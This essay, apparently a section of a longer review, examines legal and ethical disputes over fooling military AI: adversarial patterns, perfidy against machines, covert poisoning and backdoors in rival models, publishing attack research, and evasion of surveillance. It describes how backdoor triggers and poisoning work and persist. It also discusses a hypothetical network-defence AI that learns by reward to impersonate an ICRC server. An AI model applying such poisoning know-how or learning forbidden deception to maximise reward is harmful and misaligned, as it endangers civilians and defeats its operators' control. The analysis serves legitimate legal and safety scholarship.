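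The orange trucks near Mariupol are harder to judge if Russia wants them to pass for road-maintenance vehicles. Jonathan Kwik of the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, discusses false civilian identities with Adriaan Wiese in the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025). They write that international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, prohibits feigning civilian status mainly when somebody does so to kill, injure or capture. A disguised truck that only carries supplies past a drone would probably not break that rule, but soldiers who opened fire from it would. The disguise could also endanger real maintenance crews if drone operators stopped trusting orange vehicles.

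Soldiers could wear sunglasses that make an autonomous tank's software label them as staff of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). If the glasses carry a visible red cross, the soldiers have misused the emblem. If the glasses look ordinary, Article 37 doesn't prohibit the soldiers from walking past the tank, or from destroying it if it has no crew, because neither act harms anyone and the article covers only harm to people. If the soldiers use the false label to get close and kill enemy troops, lawyers disagree about whether this is perfidy, because only the software was deceived about their status.

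The third case comes from the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), where Kwik imagines a town occupied by a country called Alpha. A market vendor hands out turtle figurines with a pattern like the one that made software classify a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle, and Alpha's automatic sentry guns then shoot dozens of villagers. Investigators find that Alpha's enemy, Beta, made the figurines and had them smuggled into the town to cause the shootings. Kwik concludes that handing out the turtles was itself an attack, which Beta carried out through Alpha's guns, and that it broke the ban on attacking civilians. Establishing this violation doesn't require showing perfidy, because Beta wanted the guns to shoot civilians.

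### Kwik's five strategies

Kwik (2024) explains the reasoning behind this conclusion in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* He is mainly concerned that both sides may deny being the attacker, so that neither checks for civilians. To decide who has the attacker's duties, he sorts counter-AI measures (anything a belligerent does to make an opponent's AI system fail) by what the deceiver wants and expects to happen.

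| Strategy | What the deceiver wants | Harm the deceiver intends or expects | Is the measure an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military false positive | The system attacks its owner's forces | Intends harm to those forces, may expect harm to civilians | Yes |
| Civilian false positive | The system attacks civilians | Intends harm to civilians | Yes, and an unlawful one |
| Agnostic false positive | The system wastes its fire on anything else | Intends no particular harm, but may expect some | Yes, if the harm is foreseeable |
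| False negative | The system misses the deceiver's forces | Little or none | Usually not |
| Random drop | The system performs worse in any way | Often unable to predict it | Depends on how foreseeable the harm is |

Kwik borrows his categories of intent from criminal law. A deceiver may want the harm, know with near certainty that it will happen, or suspect that it very probably will. In the first two strategies, the deceiver wants violence, so the deception counts as an attack. Making an enemy drone fire on its owner's tanks can be lawful, but the deceiver must weigh the danger to civilians near those tanks, as if it had fired a missile at the tanks itself.

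An agnostic false positive is a diversion. Kwik's historical example is the false intelligence that Britain fed to Germany in the Second World War, which caused German forces to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. Britain presumably wanted only to draw the bombs away from military targets, not to destroy English homes. Under Kwik's test, a deception can be an attack even if the deceiver has no wish to harm civilians. If a pattern makes a drone swarm detect tanks where there are none, the deceiver can expect little harm in an empty field but a lot in a town, so using the pattern in a town is an attack.

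Kwik usually doesn't count causing a false negative as an attack, because it makes the system less violent. He notes a broader view under which seriously reducing an enemy's military capacity is enough to count as one. That view would make little practical difference for a hidden tank, because the deceiver could easily take the required precautions when the pattern adds hardly any risk to civilians.

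Random drop resembles a smokescreen that makes guided bombs less accurate without determining where they land. The aim may be to make the owner lose trust in the system and withdraw it. In Kwik's example, the system protects convoys from ambushes. If a pattern makes the system unreliable in cities, the deceiver can expect it to fire on some civilians, so using the pattern may count as an attack.

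Kwik also considers a pattern that makes surveillance software detect dozens of nonexistent civilians on the roof of a military compound. The software's owner may then call off a strike as disproportionate. The law forbids using civilians as human shields. Kwik's first instinct is that this isn't shielding, since no real civilian is in danger, but he accepts that lawyers could reasonably argue either way.

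### When an attacker's duties pass to the deceiver

If someone hacks a drone and flies it into a house, the hacker is clearly the attacker. Someone who deceives a drone with a printed pattern has much less control over it, and the drone's owner still launches it and chooses where to send it. Kwik starts from the Oslo Manual, a set of non-binding rules that legal experts published in 2020, which covers this kind of partial control over a weapon. Under the manual, responsibility passes to the person interfering if they knowingly direct the weapon at a chosen target, or if they intend it to hit civilians or strike indiscriminately. If it was foreseeable that the interference would make the weapon indiscriminate, but nobody intended this, the manual suggests that the owner still has the legal duties of an attacker.

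William Boothby, a legal scholar whom Kwik cites, makes a similar distinction. He uses the term "parry" for turning violence away from its intended target without trying to use the weapon for one's own purposes. In his view, a parry does not make the defender an attacker.

Kwik goes further than the Oslo Manual. He argues that foreseeable harm should be enough to make the deceiver responsible, because the system's owner often can't detect a pattern before it causes an error. If only the deceiver knows that the guns will fire in error, no one else can take precautions. The deceiver must then check that the likely targets are lawful, decide whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and reduce it where possible, for instance by using the pattern only when few civilians are nearby.

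The owner must still test and monitor the system, make it resistant to known countermeasures, and step in if it starts to endanger civilians. Kwik limits this to countermeasures that the owner could foresee and identify. When a countermeasure isn't an attack, the deceiver must still take constant care to spare civilians, but doesn't have to weigh civilian harm against military advantage.

The framework is harder to apply when the deceiver's own civilians are at risk. In one incident in CCDCOE's exercise, a state hacks an incoming missile and sends it into the enemy's territory, where it hits civilians, which counts as an attack. In another, the state knowingly sends the missile into a neighbourhood it controls. CCDCOE does not call this an attack, since the state didn't direct it "against the adversary", but treats it as a violation of the right to life under human rights law. This problem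 doesn't arise in Kwik's turtle example because Alpha controlled the town. But a defender will often use patterns on ground it holds. If patterned roofs in Beta's own city make Alpha's drones fire at random and kill Beta's citizens, Beta might be an attacker under Kwik's test but not under CCDCOE's.

Proving what a deceiver knew will also be hard. Kwik suggests inferring it from the countermeasure's design. He also advises the weapon's owners to keep good records, because they may be the only ones able to work out what went wrong. But an army may be reluctant to publish records that show how to fool its own weapons.

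### A backdoor that behaves unpredictably

Kwik considers backdoors the measures most likely to qualify as attacks. He argues that the person with the trigger chooses when and where the system fails, and so almost certainly wanted whatever happened. Tests on detectors suggest that this inference is too strong. In the TNO experiment on military vehicles, the poisoned detectors often made the intended error just as frequently without the trigger. Some of the *BadDet* backdoors mostly stopped working after retraining.

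Suppose Beta plants a backdoor meant to make Alpha's drones ignore any vehicle with a white panel on its roof. Alpha, unaware of the backdoor, later retrains the model on new footage. The panel now makes the model label ordinary cars nearby as tanks, but Beta doesn't know this because it can't see the model's output.

When Beta plants the backdoor, it can't foresee any particular death, so planting it is probably not an attack. Kwik reasons similarly about a case where poisoning makes a system more aggressive but takes place a month before the system's owner decides where to use it. He adds that the poisoning may still breach the duty of constant care.

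When Beta first drives its marked trucks past a drone, it expects the drone not to recognize them as targets, but the drone destroys a civilian car instead. Beta didn't foresee this, so the attacker's duties stay with Alpha. But Alpha only had to guard against problems it could foresee and identify, and even a careful tester may miss a backdoor. It is therefore possible that a civilian was killed without either side breaking a rule.

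If Beta learns of the strike and realises that the panel caused it, harm from the next use is foreseeable, so Beta then has an attacker's duties even though the panel and the model haven't changed. This gives Beta a reason not to find out what its trigger does. Lawyers could reduce the problem by reading the duty of constant care as a duty to investigate, but Kwik doesn't say how much testing this would require of a deceiver.

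Kwik acknowledges a similar gap in his 2024 scenarios. Intruder drones could feed false messages to an enemy swarm whose behaviour emerges from many small interactions. Both sides might be unable to predict the result, and he accepts that his framework may then not make clear who is responsible.

### Whether anyone can betray a machine's trust

The dispute over whether deceiving a machine can be perfidy began with cyberattacks on people rather than patterns on uniforms. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential but unofficial guide to the law on cyber operations, discusses malware that a pacemaker accepts as a genuine update from its manufacturer. The malware then kills the wearer, who is a lawful military target. Most of the manual's experts considered this perfidy, but others disagreed because the attack did not deceive a human being.

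Price sides with the minority, arguing from the wording of Article 37 that only a person can be an "adversary" who is killed, injured or captured. In his view, only people have confidence or beliefs, whereas a computer processes its input as programmed. He also notes that the rules of the International Criminal Court and the US law on military commissions both refer to the confidence or belief of "one or more persons".

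Price also thinks the law should stay this way. The ban on perfidy lets enemies trust an offer of surrender and stops them from exploiting each other's respect for civilians. He doubts that protecting computers from deception would serve either purpose. The law already lets an army use stolen enemy passwords, on the grounds that the enemy should guard them, and he would apply the same reasoning to military software.

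This leads to odd results, as Price admits. There is perfidy if the wearer has to tap "accept" on a phone to install the false update, but not if the pacemaker installs it automatically, although the malware and the death are the same. The result can depend just as much on the design of a weapon. The deceiver has fooled a person if an operator sees the label "aid worker", believes it and cancels a strike, but not if the software cancels the strike without telling anyone.

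In his 2024 article Kwik also preferred the strict reading, but he, Samuel White and Dora Velenczei argue against it in the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026). They imagine a convoy of unmanned vehicles that broadcasts humanitarian codes and moves like a medical evacuation. The defender's surveillance software classifies it as medical, and another automated system holds fire. The convoy then launches attack drones that kill people.

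White, Kwik and Velenczei call deceiving a targeting system perfidy if the deceiver simulates a sign of protection, aims it at the enemy's software, causes the enemy to hold back as the law requires, and exploits that restraint to harm people. They argue that the software has relied on the sign in the sense that matters, even if it has no beliefs, because it did what the law required of the people who deployed it.

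Their main practical argument against allowing fake medical signs is a "compliance paradox". A system that holds fire on 99% of vehicles with medical signs will also spare a convincing fake 99% of the time. A badly made system that holds fire on only half of them would be harder to exploit. If the law permitted such fakes, an army would have a reason to make its weapons respect protected signs less, which would endanger real medical crews.

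Price anticipated part of this objection. He discusses stickers that software reads as a red cross but people can't see, and suggests widening the ban on misusing emblems to cover them. That would help medical staff and others with a recognised emblem, but most civilians have none. If soldiers can lawfully trick a weapon into labelling them civilians and then kill from close range, there is still an incentive to build weapons with weaker safeguards for civilians.

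The functional argument explains the rule's purpose more persuasively, but White and colleagues go too far in claiming that existing law "comfortably" covers such cases, because they don't address the phrase "one or more persons" in the International Criminal Court's rules. A state might therefore breach Article 37 by deceiving a machine while no individual could be convicted for it in that court. The Case Matrix Network, a legal reference service, reports no international case law on the court's crime of treacherous killing or wounding, so judges have yet to settle the point.

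### When the pattern has no recognisable emblem

A patch of coloured noise that makes software return "aid worker" is harder to describe in court than a false red cross. White and colleagues discuss seemingly random radio noise that an opposing system identifies as a medical convoy. They treat it like a false emblem if somebody designed it to obtain legal protection and then exploited that protection, which makes the deceiver's intent decisive.

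The deceiver may not know what label the enemy's system returns. Suppose a detector gives a soldier a score of 0.8 for "soldier" and 0.1 for "aid worker", and two different patterns each change these scores to 0.2 and 0.6. The maker of the first pattern wanted only to lower the "soldier" score, while the maker of the second wanted to raise the "aid worker" score. Kwik calls the first case an agnostic false negative and the second a specific false negative. The soldiers wearing the patterns would see no difference, because the weapon doesn't fire in either case.

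The code used to compute the patterns could show the difference, because the search either moves away from the correct label or towards a chosen wrong one, as with the gradient sign step. If the makers used a substitute model with no class for aid workers, they could hardly have aimed for that label. But an investigator would need the files, and the army that made the patterns would have little reason to hand them over.

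The functional reading has a more basic problem if the detector has only two labels for people, "soldier" and "civilian". Any pattern that lowers the probability of "soldier" then raises the probability of "civilian" by the same amount, so even ordinary camouflage might make the software treat a soldier as protected. If obtaining the "civilian" label were enough for perfidy, wearing a lawful uniform could become a war crime because of the labels the enemy chose. The functional reading therefore needs a limit, such as requiring evidence that the deceiver sought protected status and not just a lower chance of detection.

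A wider ban on misusing emblems would need a similar limit. The current ban is absolute, which is fair when a soldier can see the red cross on his own vehicle, but someone who prints an abstract pattern may not know that a machine will treat it as an emblem. Price's proposal covers only images that someone intends a machine to read as an emblem. The boundaries are unclear even for ordinary digital signs, and the Tallinn experts disagreed about whether a false email address from the ICRC's domain counts as misuse.

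### What a human operator can prevent

Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, argue that these weaknesses strengthen the case for keeping people in control of weapons. Slightly altered images have led software to classify a school bus as an ostrich, an error no human operator would make. A person can therefore act as a "fail-safe" against such errors.

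In 2021, the ICRC called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Amoroso and colleagues point out that a deliberate attack can suddenly make a predictable system unpredictable. A strict version of the second ban might therefore cover almost any weapon that relies on a neural network to recognise targets, since its owner can't rule out every pattern that might fool it.

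Operators may not be able to check every classification, but they can check the objects the software recommends as targets if there are few enough. Suppose the software classifies 2,000 objects in an hour of footage and a person needs ten seconds to check each one. Checking them all would take more than five and a half hours. If the software recommends 20 of them as targets, an operator can check those in about three and a half minutes.

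An operator who had to approve each shot by Alpha's sentry guns could have seen that the villagers were carrying turtle figurines, since a camera sharp enough to pick up a detailed pattern on a figurine will usually show its shape too. As in RAND's scenario, though, the operator would never see what the software missed, including soldiers it had labelled as aid workers.

Amoroso and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can also target systems that only advise people, including the explanations those systems give. In one experiment they cite, a slightly altered photograph of a truck was still labeled correctly, but the software's explanation attributed the label to the cloudy sky. An operator who relies on such explanations may reject a correct warning or accept a false one. They therefore see protection against such attacks as part of meaningful human control and don't consider an operator's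 presence enough.

They also support a proposal for weapons to automatically record the operator's part in each engagement, so that inspectors can examine the record if they suspect illegal autonomous use. Similar records would help investigators apply Kwik's framework by showing what the software reported and what the operator knew.

### Systems that learn to pose as the Red Cross

Most of these disputes concern people who deliberately deceive a machine, but Kwik and Wiese consider a machine that learns a forbidden deception without anyone telling it to. Their example is software that learns by trial and error to defend a military computer network. Its designers reward it for reducing successful attacks and allow it to set up decoys.

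Suppose an ordinary decoy leads to ten successful attacks a week and one that looks like an ICRC server leads to two, because the enemy respects the law. Software that judges decoys only by the number of successful attacks will choose the false ICRC server. Kwik and Wiese infer this from the known abilities of such systems and don't report an actual case. They think it is feasible because the software could learn from past data that attackers tend to leave ICRC systems alone.

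Perfidy requires an intent to betray, which a decoy's operators may lack, and harm, which a purely defensive decoy may not cause. The ban on misusing the ICRC's emblem requires neither. Kwik and Wiese conclude that a decoy displaying the emblem would break this ban even if no operator wanted or expected it to do so, and whether it fooled a person or another machine. They are less certain about a decoy that imitates only the ICRC's network address, since it's unclear which digital signs count as emblems. Posing as a civilian network for defensive purposes seems to be permitted.

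Deception is harder to police if it also kills people. White and colleagues limit their definition of perfidy to deliberate deception by designers or operators, and warn that a state could falsely claim that its system had learned to deceive by itself. Investigators would need access to the software and its design history to test that claim.

Kwik and Wiese suggest adding human-supervised training that teaches the software which identities it must not copy. They also want protected organisations to adopt digital signs that others can't easily forge. The ICRC has developed an Authenticated Digital Emblem, which uses cryptographic certificates to prove that a system is entitled to protection.

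An aid convoy could perhaps broadcast a similar signed message to targeting systems, so that a printed pattern alone would not be enough to pass as an aid convoy. But a weapon must not treat a missing signal as permission to fire, because the convoy's transmitter might fail and the law also protects civilians who carry no sign.

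## Ethical disputes over covert poisoning and attack research

The law on ruses and perfidy applies once fighting has begun, but anyone who wants to poison an enemy's detector has to act while the model is being trained, probably in peacetime. A US Army lawyer has proposed doing this to rival armies. A related dispute among researchers is whether to publish attacks that armies, criminals and protesters can all use.

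### The proposal to poison rivals' military AI

In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), published on the US Military Academy's law-of-war blog Articles of War, the lawyer Aaron Conti argues that the United States should secretly corrupt the training data of military AI in countries such as China and Russia. Enemy drones might then fail to recognise American vehicles.

His legal basis is Title 50 of the US Code, which allows covert action abroad if the president formally approves it and Congress receives notice. Intelligence agencies would lead, with technical help from the military. His argument covers who in Washington could order the poisoning, but not whether international law permits it.

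Conti thinks an insider, such as a compromised engineer, would have the best chance of success, though using one is the hardest and riskiest method. He also recommends backdoors and gradual poisoning, which adds many small distortions.

The poisoning itself uses no physical force, and it would be cheap to carry out but expensive to find and repair. Commanders who stopped trusting their software might also go back to slower human decisions. Conti doesn't think the law of armed conflict binds such operations in peacetime, but he would still follow three of its principles: planners should poison only military systems, expect a concrete military advantage, and design triggers that work only in "clearly defined military scenarios".

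No single kind of poisoning offers all these benefits, so a planner would have to choose between precision and spreading doubt. Gradual distortion has no trigger to confine its effects. A backdoor has one, but commanders have no reason to distrust their software while the backdoor stays hidden.

### Sabotage before a war

Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law scholars, had already examined the international law in a chapter of a 2024 book on big data and armed conflict. They summarise it in Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*. They consider sabotaging the data behind China's AI development in general, not only its weapons. Their argument has three steps:

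1. Poisoning data would probably not amount to a use of force, which the UN Charter forbids except in cases such as self-defence. The United States therefore wouldn't need to show that it was defending itself.
2. A separate rule forbids coercing another state in matters it is free to decide for itself. Whether poisoning breaks this rule depends on the intended result. Trying to dictate China's actions might break it, while a carefully limited operation that merely slows a project might not.
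3. No rule forbids cyber sabotage as such, just as none forbids espionage.

Corn and Jensen stress that they are not advocating such operations, but they point out that states have long sabotaged each other outside open war. In 1916, before the United States entered the First World War, Germany destroyed two million tons of war supplies in New York harbour. In the early 1980s the United States supplied the Soviet Union with doctored software that, by Corn and Jensen's account, led to a major pipeline disaster. Both examples ended in physical destruction, so they are poor evidence that sabotage stays limited.

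Their legal tests also do little to protect civilians. They write that the nature of the data is not the key legal factor, so a planner could pass both tests and still corrupt data that civilians rely on. Conti's voluntary limits are stricter in this respect.

Samuel White, who also argued that deceiving a machine can be perfidy, sees a gap in the law where Corn and Jensen see room to act. In Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026 – Poisoned Wells Before The War* (2026), he writes that the law of armed conflict covers harm from poisoned data during a war but not the earlier poisoning itself. Human rights law fills only part of the gap, because it applies only to a limited extent outside a state's own territory and the culprit is hard to identify.

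White compares poisoned data with contaminated fuel. Contaminating an armoured vehicle's fuel causes immediate harm and has few consequences for civilians, but poisoned data may show no effect for years, spread to civilian systems and be very hard to remove.

He proposes using the Martens Clause, a provision in law-of-war treaties under which principles of humanity apply where the treaties have no specific rule. He accepts that most lawyers confine the clause to armed conflict and that it gives no precise rules. It would still focus attention on whether harm was foreseeable, whether civilians depend on the system, and whether anyone can control or reverse the effects.

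White cites Emily Bobenrieth, another US Army lawyer, as also finding a legal gap. But her account of an expert panel, *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2025), reports that existing law still applies to AI-enabled cyber operations and has only become more complex to follow. The panel discussed operations during armed conflict, where White also thinks the law works fairly well, so its conclusion doesn't contradict his point about peacetime.

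Supporters of poisoning could reply that a gap in the rules does not prohibit it, and that it may save lives. If poisoning makes an enemy drone miss an American vehicle in a later war, the crew survives, and nobody had to bomb the drone factory. The president and Congress also provide some oversight. However, neither represents the foreign civilians at risk, and rival governments can use the same reasoning. Conti himself warns of retaliation and considers the United States particularly vulnerable because it relies on open, commercial and foreign data.

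Whether poisoning prevents more deaths than it causes is a factual question, but secrecy makes it hard to answer. Even a good answer wouldn't settle whether a government may endanger foreign civilians in peacetime to protect its soldiers in a war that may never come. That depends on how much weight people give to the civilians and the soldiers.

### Can anyone aim a poison?

Planners can avoid endangering civilian systems only if they know where the poisoned data will go. Hershkovitz describes a "one-to-many" risk, in which one corrupted dataset or base model affects every system built on it. Armies and the companies that run power grids and transport adapt the same public models. An attacker who bought the expired domains in LAION's dataset, for example, would have reached everyone who downloaded images from them, not just one army.

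Conti's preference for insiders is the best answer to this objection. An agent inside a weapons contractor's laboratory could corrupt pictures that only that laboratory uses, but can't stop the contractor from later using a model trained on them in border cameras or driver-assistance software. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that the gap between civilian and military uses of modern AI is unusually small. They also note that a civilian object becomes a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action, but that it is unclear when this applies to shared models or training data. A planner trying to follow the principle of distinction may therefore not know whether a shared dataset is a permitted target.

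A narrow trigger could limit the damage after the data has spread. A poisoned model in a civilian car does little harm if its trigger never appears on civilian roads. Hershkovitz suggests cues that might appear only in wartime, such as a pattern on military vehicles or a particular kind of radio interference. But the cue would also activate the backdoor in peacetime. If soldiers respond to a flood in vehicles with the pattern, every copy of the model that processes images of them may fail.

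Experiments have given mixed results on whether backdoors respond only to their triggers. Shirts in other colours didn't set off the backdoor planted with the blue bear T-shirt, but TNO's poisoned detectors often made the intended mistake without their patch. A state could measure how specific its own trigger was if it had the rival's finished model, but an agent who only supplies pictures may never see that model.

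The evidence on how long poisoning lasts is also mixed. White writes that removing it completely is often impossible, but retraining largely removed some of the *BadDet* backdoors. Hershkovitz considers full retraining on verified clean data the most reliable remedy. But the owner has to suspect poisoning first, and the failures may look like ordinary errors.

The poisoner could disclose the trigger when the war ends, much as armies hand over maps of minefields, which would let owners test and retrain their models. This is the strongest reply to the objection that the poison outlasts the conflict. But disclosure would expose the agents and methods behind an operation meant to stay deniable. A government that withholds the trigger for that reason puts its secrets ahead of the safety of whoever uses the model next.

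A backdoor that works as planned can also get the wrong people killed. Suppose a drone attacks whichever object has the highest "tank" score, provided the score is above 0.5. An American tank scores 0.9 and a bus behind it scores 0.55. If the backdoor lowers the tank's score to 0.2, the drone attacks the bus.

In the poisoner's defence, the drone would have attacked the bus on any day when no tank was in view, so its owner had already fielded a dangerous weapon. Bobenrieth's panel also thought commanders must watch for signs that poisoning or anything else has stopped an AI system from working as intended. But an undetectable backdoor gives them few signs to watch for. Under Kwik's proposed test of foreseeable harm, the poisoner may then have the legal duties of an attacker.

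Conti recognises that misidentification could lead to physical destruction, but when he discusses civilian deaths, he mostly worries that a rival would blame the United States. He also lists "misfires" among the effects that would weaken an enemy. This is hard to reconcile with precise control, because the poisoner can't choose where a misfired weapon lands.

### Whether to publish attacks

Research papers have made poisoning methods and adversarial patterns widely available. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives three reasons to study such weaknesses: real attackers will exploit them if they can gain from it, deliberate attacks reveal worst cases that random tests miss, and the failures help measure how far models are from human abilities. The last two reasons hold even if nobody attacks. The first is less certain in some fields, and the paper acknowledges that people may have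 little financial reason to harm self-driving cars.

The argument against publishing attacks is that it also gives methods to people who want to use them. Soldiers do study published attacks. In *Negative, suppression is VOID*, a paper for the US Marine Corps staff college, Strom (2021) reviewed the literature on adversarial examples and data poisoning to learn how to deceive AI on the battlefield. The paper does not show that soldiers have used any of these attacks.

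Publishing a pattern can clearly help people defend against it. Swearingen evidently expects this, since he keeps his strongest patterns offline. Published attacks also expose weak defences, as Cao and colleagues' patches did with PAD.

Publishing backdoor research is harder to justify, because a defender who learns how a backdoor is planted still doesn't know which trigger an attacker will choose. Publication helps only if somebody develops a good general scanner, and TrojAI's scanners often failed on unfamiliar models. The usual compromise in software security, reporting a flaw privately and publishing after the company has fixed it, also works poorly when nobody has a complete fix. Researchers can instead publish a method and withhold the finished pattern, but then others can't check whether the pattern works.

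In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, tried to make researchers consider such questions by requiring every paper to include a statement of its possible good and bad effects on society. Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial for Good?*, examined the conference's 91 papers on attacks and defences, 88 of which had a statement.

| Content of the statement | Papers, out of 88 |
|---|---|
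| Mostly repeated the paper's conclusions or plans | 58 |
| Mentioned any negative effect | 45 |
| Mentioned a security risk, usually misuse of attacks | 23 |
| Discussed the ethics of carrying out the research | 5 |
| Treated robustness against attack as a goal in itself | 62 |
| Described attackers as bad and defenders as good | 38 |

Only about a quarter of the statements written under the rule mentioned security risks. The data cover one conference in one year, and a short compulsory statement may not show what researchers think. Albert and colleagues, who argue that the field should do more to develop socially beneficial attacks, also classified the statements themselves.

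Scholars who reviewed 91 papers found that 32 had military funding. They caution that such funding doesn't directly produce offensive technology, but object that researchers seldom discussed how it might affect their work's impact.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry that governments will restrict research too much, because officials who don't know which civilian work matters for weapons may ban publications or limit researchers' travel as a precaution. Simmons-Edler's group instead wants institutions to disclose military funding and suggests considering review boards, like those for biosafety, for research with military uses.

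Some of this dispute is factual. Researchers could follow published attacks for several years and count how many led to a fix and how many were used to cause harm. But people would still disagree about what counts as harm. For example, if publication led to a better defence against patterned clothing, a police force would see that as a benefit, while someone who wants to avoid police cameras would see it as a harm.

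### Evasion as protection from surveillance

Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, argue that the word "attacker" hides this conflict. They note that DARPA called for machine learning "incapable of being deceived" without specifying who might do the deceiving. It could be a thief, but also a protester under an authoritarian government, or a researcher investigating whether a company used people's photographs without permission.

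The case for evasion is strongest when people have no other way to refuse surveillance. Clearview AI once required anyone who wanted to opt out of its face-recognition database to send a picture of a government identity document. Altering a photograph doesn't require the company's cooperation. Photographers at a protest, for example, could publish altered pictures that make it harder for software to identify the people in them.

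As Albert and colleagues acknowledge, a face-recognition system can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber. A pattern that hides the protester can therefore hide the robber too, and a defence against either works against both. A robber who can already wear a mask may gain little from patterned clothing, but the clothing can also hide the body from a person detector, which a mask usually doesn't.

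Albert and colleagues also warn of an arms race. In their scenario, a government responds to masks with software that can recognise partly covered faces. Protesters switch to patterned clothing and then to printed glasses, and the government turns to identifying people by their irises or the way they walk. They use this scenario to criticise researchers who strengthen surveillance systems, but it could equally be an argument against evasion, because each new disguise gives the government a reason for its next step. Since the scenario is hypothetical, it can't show whether the government would have adopted more invasive methods anyway.

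Albert and colleagues recommend that vendors refuse clients with poor human rights records and decline to strengthen systems against protesters. They also want the systems to record how clients use them and what attacks occur. Outside inspectors could use these records to detect abuse, but the police could use them to find people who tried to hide. Albert and colleagues admit that voluntary measures have had limited success in stopping authoritarian governments from abusing commercial spyware.

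*Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) later defined acceptable attacks as those that have a legitimate human rights or humanitarian motive and introduce no new kind of harm to society. This definition raises the problem of the protester and the robber again, because a camera can't detect the wearer's motive. The condition about new harm is also hard to meet, since a shirt that hides a protester from a street camera might also hide him from a self-driving car.

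In *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020), Albert, Delano and colleagues admit that better attacks could help people evade the police, and that others could use the same techniques against the groups these researchers want to protect. They still value individual freedom above the state's security interests. Someone who fears crime more, or trusts the police more, could accept the same facts and reach the opposite conclusion.

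A civilian whom a detector misses is safer from an autonomous weapon that fires at every person it finds, but a weapon designed to spare civilians may need to detect them first. Suppose its software cancels a strike if it finds more than three civilians near the target. If five are there but the software misses three who are wearing patterned clothing, it counts only two and the strike goes ahead. The people wearing the clothing probably don't know which kind of weapon is overhead. Soldiers can wear the same clothing as lawful camouflage, so an army has a reason to build detectors that overcome it, even if civilians wear it too.

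### Testing on people

People who rely on a shirt to avoid arrest need to know whether it works on someone like them. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* examined seven studies of patches, hats, clothing and glasses designed to fool cameras. One study didn't report how many people tested its patch in person. The others were tested on 1, 1, 3, 5, 5 and 10 people, often the researchers or their friends and colleagues. Only one study reported the participants' race. Some later tests have been as small. For example, VFACamou was tested on a single wearer.

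Tests on such small groups are weak evidence of how well a design works for other people. Suppose a shirt hides all five people who try it. If it worked on only 55% of wearers, five successes in a row would still happen about one time in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). With 60 successes out of 60, the same calculation would give a rate of at least about 95%, provided the 60 people resembled future wearers. Height, weight and fit may change how a printed pattern hangs, and skin colour or texture may affect some designs worn on the face.

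None of the seven studies described how participants gave consent or mentioned approval by an ethics board, although Albert and colleagues write that US law requires researchers to consult one for work with human subjects. The researchers may not have thought of themselves and their friends as research subjects. Only one study discussed possible harm to participants. Its researchers shone infrared light on people's faces and limited the number of volunteers because of the medical risk.

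Albert and colleagues recommend testing on more varied groups, especially the people most affected by surveillance, such as Black people, transgender people and sex workers. They also want journals and conferences to make researchers state the limits of their tests clearly. PETS, a conference on privacy technology, already required authors to acknowledge limits concerning particular groups.

Recruiting the people most at risk could expose them to harm, because testing creates pictures of them and they may have good reason to avoid cameras. Albert and colleagues recognise that researchers with little experience of such work could cause harm, and hope that ethics boards will prevent it. A study of clothing could recruit people of many shapes and sizes without seeking out those most at risk. This would work less well for face recognition if skin colour affects the result.

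Testing on more volunteers could show whether a design works equally well on different bodies, but it would not settle who should bear the risks of the test or whether protecting future wearers justifies improving a tool that offenders can also use.
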